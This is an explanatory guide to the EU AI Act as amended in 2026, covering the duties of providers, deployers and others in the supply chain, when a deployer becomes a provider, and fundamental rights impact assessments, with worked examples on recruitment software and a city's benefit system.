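# Who must do what under the EU AI Act: providers, deployers and fundamental rights impact assessments

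## Who is responsible for a high-risk AI system, and for what?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-generated content, and sets its strictest rules for systems it labels high-risk, which companies may sell and use only under detailed conditions. The Act makes each condition the duty of the company that builds the system, its representative in the EU, the importer, the reseller, or the organisation that uses it.

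The EU first amended the Act in 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation records that the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, where the national governments sit, took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended Act with the changes marked.

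### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services such as credit, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

A listed system is exempt from the strict rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. So a tool that converts CVs into a common file format might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be.

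An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment before the product is sold. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist users or improve performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

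### A chain taken from product safety law

The recitals of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refer to the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 on how companies market goods and how authorities police them. The framework uses the same method for products as different as toys and lifts. The legislature sets essential requirements. The manufacturer checks the product against them and affixes the CE marking to declare that it conforms. Importers and distributors check that the manufacturer has done this, and national authorities inspect products on sale. The manufacturer does most of the work because it controls the design. Importers also have to check because the manufacturer may be in a country where EU authorities can't reach it.

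This model is practical for AI because many high-risk systems sit inside products already regulated under it, and Article 8(2) lets a company include its AI testing and paperwork in the procedures it already runs for the product. The model works less well for software that decides who gets a job interview, because the harm depends a good deal on who uses the tool and how, and product safety law has traditionally placed few duties on users. The Act therefore adds the deployer, with its own list of duties, to the end of the chain.

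### The five roles

Article 3 defines each role by what an organisation does with a system:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and under its own name or trademark places it on the market or puts it into service. Giving the system away free makes no difference.
- An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that has accepted a written mandate to carry out a provider's duties on its behalf.
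- An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market.
- A deployer is a person or body using a system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

"Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply of a system in the EU, so a reseller further down the chain only makes it available. "Putting into service" means supplying a system directly to the deployer for first use, or for one's own use. The Act calls all five, and manufacturers that sell AI as part of their products, "operators".

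One organisation can hold several roles. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it on its own customers is both provider and deployer, and must meet both sets of duties. An importer that uses a copy of a system in its own personnel department is also the deployer of that copy. After the sale, a reseller or user that rebrands or substantially alters a system can become its provider under Article 25.

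### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 set out the technical requirements, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering both its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The system must log events automatically and allow a human overseer to disregard its output or stop it. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may create risks.

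The Act doesn't give a figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy or for "sufficiently representative" data. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, which is why their absence has affected the timetable so much.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a documented quality management system with thirteen elements, including a compliance strategy, test procedures and an accountability framework for management and staff. The provider should implement it in a way that is proportionate to the size of the company. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the AI system goes on the market, and any logs under its control for at least six months.

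A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that it meets the technical requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself. According to a recital to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list for which outside assessors need to be designated. For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI requirements to it. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, where Article 49 requires it, registers the system.

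The provider's duties continue after the sale. A provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the authorised representative and the importers. The provider must also investigate the causes and notify the market surveillance authorities if the system presents a risk under Article 79(1), which roughly means that it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. Article 21 requires the provider to hand over documentation and logs when an authority makes a reasoned request.

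### Representatives, importers and distributors

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it makes a high-risk system available there. The representative verifies that the declaration and technical documentation exist and that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment. It keeps copies for ten years, and authorities can address it in place of the provider. Under Article 22(4), a representative that has reason to consider that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and immediately tell the market surveillance authority that it has done so and why. The provider then cannot lawfully go on supplying the system in the EU until it finds another representative.

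Before placing a system on the market, the importer must verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and appointed a representative, that the technical documentation exists, and that the CE marking, declaration and instructions are in place. If the importer has sufficient reason to think that the system does not conform, or that someone has falsified the system or its documentation, it must not place the system on the market until the provider has corrected the problem.

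Distributors have less to check. They must verify that the system has the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions, that the provider and importer have put their names on it, and that the provider has a quality management system. A distributor can presumably check the quality management system only by asking for evidence. Article 24 does not require distributors to test the software, but they must stop supplying the system if information they have gives them reason to consider that it does not meet the technical requirements.

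### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online text of the provision with a non-binding summary, shows how the deployer's duties depend on the provider's work. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must also monitor the system in operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

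Deployers also have duties concerning the people their systems affect. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about individuals must tell those individuals that they are subject to the system. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

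| Role | Before sale or use | When something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Arts 16–21) | Meets the technical requirements, runs quality management, assesses conformity, affixes the CE marking | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system; informs the chain; notifies authorities of a risk |
| Authorised representative (Art. 22) | Accepts the mandate, verifies and keeps the documents | Cooperates with authorities; ends the mandate if the provider breaks the law |
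| Importer (Art. 23) | Verifies the assessment, documentation, CE marking and representative | Holds the system back; reports a risk; cooperates with authorities |
| Distributor (Art. 24) | Verifies the CE marking, declaration, instructions and certain provider and importer duties | Stops supply; corrects or recalls what it has sold, or ensures that another operator does; reports a risk |
| Deployer (Art. 26) | Assigns oversight, informs workers | Suspends use; informs the provider or distributor and the authority |

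### A fault in recruitment software

Suppose an American company develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own brand. The company is the provider and needs an authorised representative in the EU. A French firm that imports the software is the importer, a German reseller that supplies it to customers is the distributor, and a private employer in Germany that uses it to draw up shortlists is the deployer. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use and involves profiling, so the exemption from high-risk status does not apply.

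After some months, the employer's personnel manager notices that the software scores applicants with a career break, most of them women, far below comparable candidates. The employer has followed the instructions, so it now has reason to think correct use may create a risk to fundamental rights. It must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the software has already caused a breach of discrimination law, the breach probably counts as a "serious incident", because the definition includes infringements of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. The employer must then immediately inform the American provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

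The American company has the main responsibility because only it can retrain or redesign the software. It must act immediately, investigate with the employer's help, and warn the authorities and the others in the supply chain.

Once the German reseller has reason to think that the software fails the technical requirements, it must stop selling it, even if the provider has not acted. For copies already sold, it must take corrective action or ensure that the provider, importer or another operator does, and it must immediately report the risk.

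The French importer must not place more copies on the market until the provider has fixed the fault, and must report the risk to the provider, the representative and the authorities. Article 23 does not require the importer to correct or recall copies already sold, although distributors have an express duty to do so. This difference is slightly odd, because the importer is closer to the American company in the supply chain than the reseller is. The importer must still cooperate with any action an authority takes.

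The representative supplies documents and cooperates when the authority asks. If the American company refuses to act, the representative must end the mandate and report it.

The responsibility would shift to the employer if the software's instructions limited it to CVs in English and the employer used it on German ones. The software might still conform, but the employer would have breached its duties on instructions and input data.

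### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of each role apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the European Union postponed the dates because the technical standards, the national authorities and the conformity assessment arrangements were all late. The legislature considered the added compliance costs of keeping the old dates unjustified. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published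 one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Companies can comply without standards, but they lose the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows the standard for a requirement is taken to meet that requirement.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's outright bans apply regardless. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the test applies to the type and model of a system. If the American company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking software in the EU in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Since "operators" includes deployers, those customers would on this wording owe none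 of the Article 26 duties either. This gives companies a fairly strong incentive to launch early and change little, though software companies may find it hard to limit changes. Article 3 does not define a significant design change, but under recital 177 of the 2024 Act the phrase is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

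This protection is temporary for older systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. That date was already in the original law, as the date list in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) confirms, although the law firm Cooley lists it among the extensions made in 2026. The deadline is better read as covering only systems already on the market, because the sentence that sets it is in a paragraph about those systems. Cooley instead describes it as a special deadline for public-sector systems generally. On the narrower reading, a new Annex III system that a company first sells to a public authority in 2028 must comply from the start.

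The content of the duties for Annex I products may still change. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B of the annex, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They need not reflect Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, so a factory running an AI-controlled machine will not necessarily have those duties.

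For the products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block) by 2 August 2027. These acts may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. A medical device manufacturer may therefore learn only a year before its deadline which provider duties it must still meet under the AI Act itself. The Commission cannot limit the deployer's duties in Article 26, so a hospital using the device can plan on the existing text.

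## When does a deployer or reseller become the provider?

A hospital that buys an AI device has only a deployer's duties as long as it uses the device as sold. If it alters the device or puts its own name on it, it can become the provider, with all the duties of that role. The rules are in Article 25, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows the text in force since July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

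- Rebranding: it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- Substantial modification: it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Change of purpose: it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one such as a chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The company that first sold the system then stops being the provider of that specific system, but remains the provider of the copies it supplies to everyone else.

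A reseller that rebrands an American company's ranking software as its own product becomes the provider, even if the code is identical. This rule is "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so the reseller can agree that the American company will keep doing the testing and paperwork. It is unclear from the wording whether such a contract also binds the authorities, so a cautious reseller should assume that they can still take action against it. Article 25 has no similar clause for companies that become providers by substantially modifying a system or changing its purpose.

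Under Article 25(3), a product manufacturer can become the provider of a high-risk AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device. This happens if the manufacturer sells the system with the product under its own name, or puts the system into service under its own name after the product has been sold. A company that buys dosing software from a specialist and builds it into its own brand of infusion pump is therefore the provider of that software.

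### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that is made after the system has gone on the market or into service and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

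Changes are judged against those planned in the first assessment, so whether a customer's change counts can depend on a file the customer did not write and may never have seen.

It is also unclear what it means to "affect" compliance. The concept of substantial modification comes from product safety law, where the test in the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Article 3(23) has no such condition, so on a literal reading even retraining that makes a system more accurate might count as a substantial modification. Authorities will probably interpret the article in light of the Blue Guide, but they don't have to.

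Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses the software to evaluate existing staff for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the software, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably qualify if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider.

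Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies. Schnurr thinks that a move from one Annex III use to another is presumably substantial, but the Act gives no threshold for expansion within a single use.
- The retailer periodically retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications. This looks like maintenance, but it can shift accuracy between demographic groups.
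- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. This should usually be safe, since a vendor that supplies the controls has presumably planned for customers to use them, though perhaps not at every setting.
- The vendor replaces the underlying AI model with a newer version. The vendor remains the provider, but it may need a new conformity assessment.

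Vendors can remove much of this uncertainty by assessing a wide range of changes at the start, though this requires more testing. A narrow assessment saves the vendor money but makes its customers more likely to become providers.

The definition also applies to one system at a time, which is a problem when one system uses another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another on the ward that sets alarm thresholds partly from that score. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so there is probably no substantial modification. The alarm system may then receive scores outside the range its own vendor validated and perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

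### Systems that keep learning

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. A system that keeps learning in use changes with every batch of data, so reassessing it each time would be unworkable. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system therefore don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation.

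Suppose a provider documents that its ranking software will update weekly from recruiters' feedback, and that it will block any update that pushes the gap in selection rates between men and women above a fixed limit. If the provider has tested the software up to that limit, the first assessment covers later versions that stay within it. An update that exceeds the limit falls outside the exclusion.

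Many small updates can add up to a different system. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become substantial in total, though he notes the extra burden. He also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, because companies that fear a new assessment may put off improvements. The worry is reasonable, but providers can often avoid the problem by planning their updates well, and a lenient threshold would expose applicants to software that nobody has assessed in its current form.

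The same concept largely decides when an older system loses its protection under Article 111(2), but it doesn't fit exactly, because a system sold before December 2027 may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. There may then be no record of planned changes to compare a later change with, so an authority would presumably compare the new design with the one first sold. If a customer made the change, that customer would seem to become the provider and have to make the old system meet the Act's full requirements.

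Schnurr recommends that the AI Office publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25. The Commission had apparently published neither by early December 2026.

### An employer and a chatbot

An employer that licenses a general-purpose chatbot for all its staff is only a deployer of an ordinary system, even if its personnel department uses the chatbot to draft job adverts. Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Writing an advert is not one of these examples. Even if an authority counted it as recruitment, it would probably qualify for the exemption for tasks that pose no significant risk.

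Recruiters then start pasting CVs into the chatbot, at first for summaries and later for side-by-side comparisons of candidates' skills and experience. They still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is close enough to selection to make the employer a provider. He argues that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of reserving strict rules for serious risks. However, a recruiter who reads only the chatbot's comparison may rely on it almost as much as on a ranking.

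Next, the employer builds a tool that sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Schnurr considers it clear that the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the chatbot itself.

The Act is less clear about a recruiter who types the same request into the chat window, but the better reading is probably that regular or authorised use changes the chatbot's purpose, while a stray query does not. The Act defines the intended purpose by the vendor's instructions, sales material and documentation, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. One could therefore argue that the recruiter has misused the chatbot without changing its purpose. But if that were true of an employer's regular practice,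 the employer could avoid a provider's duties by not building a tool, and nobody would have assessed the system that ranks its applicants.

All of this assumes that the chatbot was not high-risk to begin with. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, trethe high-risk uses of a system as part of its intended purpose if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot would then be high-risk from the start, with the vendor as its provider and the employer that ranks applicants with it as a deployer. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not change this if the vendor's advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs.

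Under the draft, the employer's role depends heavily on what the vendor has written. The employer becomes the provider when it builds the ranking tool if the vendor has consistently excluded recruitment, but if the vendor has excluded nothing, the vendor was already the provider. Vendors would have a strong reason to add exclusions, since nearly any unrestricted chatbot can rank CVs.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

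AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, make the question harder. An employer might ask an agent to help fill a vacancy, and the agent might rank the applicants without being asked to. Schnurr argues that the rule on changes of purpose fits such cases poorly, because no one has deliberately chosen the high-risk use. The Commission's draft also covers complex and agentic systems, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft's general approach to intended purpose, the vendor would be responsible if the ranking was foreseeable and the vendor had not consistently excluded it. If the vendor had excluded it, the employer would be the obvious candidate for provider, but only because of something the software did.

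Finally, the employer fine-tunes the chatbot, which means training it further on the employer's own data. The effect depends on the data and on who was the provider before:

- If the employer was already the provider of the ranking tool and now fine-tunes it on past hiring decisions, it needs a new conformity assessment unless its first one covered the change or the change does not affect compliance.
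- If the vendor was the provider, the same fine-tuning probably makes the employer the provider, unless the vendor planned for it. Past decisions can teach the system past biases, which bears directly on the technical requirements.
- If the employer uses the chatbot only for adverts and fine-tunes it to write in the company's style, it does not become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Becoming the provider of a model

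Fine-tuning also raises the separate question of whether an employer becomes the provider of the model itself. The Act has other rules for general-purpose AI models, the trained networks inside products such as chatbots. Providers of these models have duties that include documentation and copyright. An employer can be the provider of a high-risk system without being the provider of the model inside it.

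Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

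An employer is very unlikely to reach this. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text). Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model once on 10,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each would take:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Even the lower substitute threshold is nearly 8,000 times this amount. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as adding details of the new training data to the original documentation. Article 25 has no compute threshold, so fine-tuning can make an employer the provider of a high-risk system even if the run uses far too little compute to count under the model rules.

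### What the first provider owes the new one

An employer that becomes the provider of a ranking tool must document and test a system it mostly did not build. Article 25(2) therefore requires the first provider to cooperate closely and give the new provider the information, technical access and other assistance it needs, especially for the conformity assessment.

The 2026 regulation specifies what this includes where relevant. The first provider must make available technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. "Targeted" suggests less than full access to the model. For the ranking tool, it might mean giving the employer an interface for running thousands of test CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Article 25(5) preserves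 the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property.

The original provider may not know it has these duties. As Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a vendor with many customers can't easily see what each of them does with its chatbot.

The first provider has no duties under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception seems to cover only changes of purpose, since a system that a company rebrands or substantially modifies under Article 25(1) is already high-risk.

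The exception is harsh on the employer. If the vendor has clearly ruled out recruitment and the employer builds the ranking tool anyway, the employer has all the duties of a provider but no right under this paragraph to documentation, information about failure modes or test access. It may then be unable to complete the technical documentation, without which it can't lawfully use the tool. There is a good argument that this is fair, because the employer ignored a clear restriction and a vendor should not have to support a use it refused. But Schnurr finds it uncertain what form the restriction must take and whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards.

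Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exception would mean that vendors rarely have to help someone who repurposes a general-purpose system, such as an employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. If the vendor has not excluded high-risk uses, the chatbot is probably high-risk already, so the employer doesn't become a provider merely by using it this way. If the vendor has clearly excluded them, the employer does become a provider, but the vendor doesn't have to help it. For repurposed systems, the duty would mostly be limited to those with a narrow description and no explicit restriction, such as a tool sold only for summarising meetings. The more detailed duties added in 2026 would therefore mainly benefit companies that rebrand or modify systems that are already high-risk.

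### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies to every provider of a high-risk system, including one that built the system itself. The provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for that system must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final regulation expressly names AI models and provides for fines.

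The duty does not apply to those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who maintains a free code library, for example, does not have to sign agreements with every company that uses it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even under an open licence. Read literally, the Act requires a company that publishes such a model for download to have an agreement with each provider that builds a high-risk system on it, though the company may not know who those providers are.

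Article 25(4) also has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. Schnurr notes that a vendor whose clear restriction frees it from Article 25(2) might still owe assistance under Article 25(4) if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The employer's ranking tool could be such a case, because the employer changed the chatbot's purpose and the chatbot is also a component of the new tool.

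In the companion paper *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that a supplier should have these duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had such a contract and their conduct or the circumstances showed that they knew of the use and accepted it. Information would then pass along existing contracts, with the employer asking the chatbot vendor and the vendor asking the maker of the model. Schnurr argues that separate agreements with everyone are unworkable when, for instance, an agent consults a search engine while running and the search company doesn't know it is contributing to a hiring decision.

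Limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract is practical, but Article 25(4) contains no such limit. The proposal would also largely defeat the rule on open general-purpose models, since a company that publishes a model for download seldom has a contract with users about a particular system. The chain also works only if each supplier can get information from the one before it. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) hardly addresses this and asks for guidance. Both papers had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft supplies general-purpose systems and would benefit from narrower duties for suppliers, though the papers present the views as the author's own.

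Schnurr would also let a provider demand only the information it needs for a specific duty under the Act, with broader requests allowed to suppliers whose components have more influence on the system's risks. Suppliers could publish general information, share more sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, and send the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party. He concedes that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for sending information to anyone other than the provider.

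The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. They would probably help small companies most, since a start-up has little power to negotiate with the maker of a large model.

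## Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights, and how?

Most organisations that buy a high-risk system never become its provider, but some of them must still carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use it. The provider has already had to identify the system's foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but only for its customers in general. For example, a welfare office knows who its claimants are, how busy its caseworkers are and what happens to a household whose claim it wrongly refuses, while the provider mostly doesn't know these things.

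### Which deployers must do one

The duty is in Article 27, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* includes the 2026 amendments. It covers two groups:

- Bodies governed by public law, and private entities providing public services, must do a FRIA for any system that is high-risk under Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.
- Any deployer, public or private, must do one for a high-risk system that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, or that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance.

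According to *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the infrastructure exception covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Systems that are high-risk only because of Annex I are also outside Article 27, so a public hospital doesn't need a FRIA for an AI-controlled infusion pump.

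Recruitment is an Annex III use, but a private employer is not in either group merely because it ranks applicants. Secure Privacy's *FRIA Guide*, from a compliance software company, makes the common mistake of saying that private employers need a FRIA to screen job applicants. It also gives a start date that the legislature has since postponed. A bank needs a FRIA for its credit scoring but not for its hiring software. A city that ranks applicants for its own jobs needs one. On a literal reading, a private school that provides a public service also needs one, even though hiring teachers is not itself that service.

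The mistake may come from the Act's history, which Gill-Pedro (2025) recounts in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*. The Commission's original proposal contained no FRIA requirement. The European Parliament added one for all deployers of high-risk systems, and negotiations with the Council then limited it mainly to public bodies.

It is less clear which private companies provide "public services". The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links such services to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A charity that runs shelters under contract to a city is probably covered, but it is much harder to say whether a commercial landlord with 500 flats is. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission for guidance on this point.

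### The six elements, for a city's welfare claims

Suppose a city buys a system that reads applications for housing benefit and recommends approval, refusal or a request for more documents. A caseworker makes the decision. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the city must do a FRIA with these elements:

- (a) The processes in which the city will use the system, in line with its intended purpose. The city describes the path of an application from the online form to the decision letter. If it also wants to search existing claims for fraud, and the vendor never intended that, this is where the problem should come to light. The change might even make the city the provider.
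- (b) The period and frequency of use. The city plans to run the system on every new application, about 12,000 a year, for three years from January 2028.
- (c) The categories of people and groups likely to be affected. These include the applicants' partners and children as well as the applicants. The city should also look for groups whose paperwork is unusual, such as recent migrants and people with irregular incomes.
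- (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider. Suppose the instructions for use show that the system wrongly recommends refusal for 3% of applicants with steady wages and 9% of those with irregular incomes. If 2,000 of the 12,000 applicants have irregular incomes, the city can expect about 180 wrong recommendations in that group and 300 among everyone else. A sixth of the applicants would get more than a third of the errors, and some of them could lose their homes.
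- (e) How human oversight will work, according to the instructions for use. The city states who reviews the recommendations, what training they have and whether they can overrule the system. A promise that caseworkers will check every refusal is worth little if they have two minutes per file.
- (f) What the city will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. It might name an official who can switch the system off, commit to reopening past refusals, and send complaints to someone other than the original caseworker.

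The city may also want to know whether it wrongly refuses disabled people or members of an ethnic minority more often than others, which it can hardly check without sensitive data. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a, which permits but does not require deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The city must also secure the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. Because it must keep other parties from accessing the data, it would probably have to run the test itself instead of sending the files to the vendor.

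### Timing, reuse and notification

The city must finish the FRIA before it first uses the system. The Act sets no fixed schedule for repeating it, but the city must update the information when it considers that any of the six elements has changed. Extending the system to childcare support in 2029 would clearly require an update. A slow rise in the number of applicants with irregular incomes should also lead to one, but the city has to notice the rise first.

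The words "first use" leave it unclear whether older systems need a FRIA. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring these systems into line with the Act. A city that began using its system in 2026 could argue that first use has already happened, so it never has to do a FRIA. The legislature probably did not intend this, and a cautious city would do the assessment by the 2030 deadline.

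In similar cases, a deployer may rely on earlier FRIAs or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. Article 27 doesn't specify whose earlier FRIAs, so a neighbouring city with the same system could probably reuse much of the analysis of the system's errors, but hardly the parts on staffing, complaints or the local population. Relying on the provider's assessment has another drawback. Gill-Pedro notes that the Act leaves providers to judge which remaining risks are "acceptable", and that their commercial interest is in selling the system.

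After the assessment, the city must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using the AI Office's template. Deployers may be exempt from notification if an authority has allowed the system onto the market before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security (Article 46(1)). Article 27 doesn't require approval, so the city doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts using the system.

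### The overlap with the data protection impact assessment

The city will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it will use software to evaluate people systematically and will base decisions about their benefits partly on the results. The two assessments overlap, but the GDPR is stricter on several points.

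| | DPIA (GDPR, Arts 35–36) | FRIA (AI Act, Art. 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | First use of a covered high-risk system |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six elements |
| Measures | Those that address the risks | Human oversight, and those for when the risks materialise |
| Views of affected people | The organisation must seek them where appropriate | Optional |
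| Role of the authority | The organisation must consult it beforehand if a high risk would remain | The deployer notifies it of the results |

A DPIA can consider rights other than privacy, since the GDPR refers to "rights and freedoms" generally. But it starts from the processing of personal data, and a city could complete a respectable DPIA without asking whether its caseworkers will overrule the system in practice.

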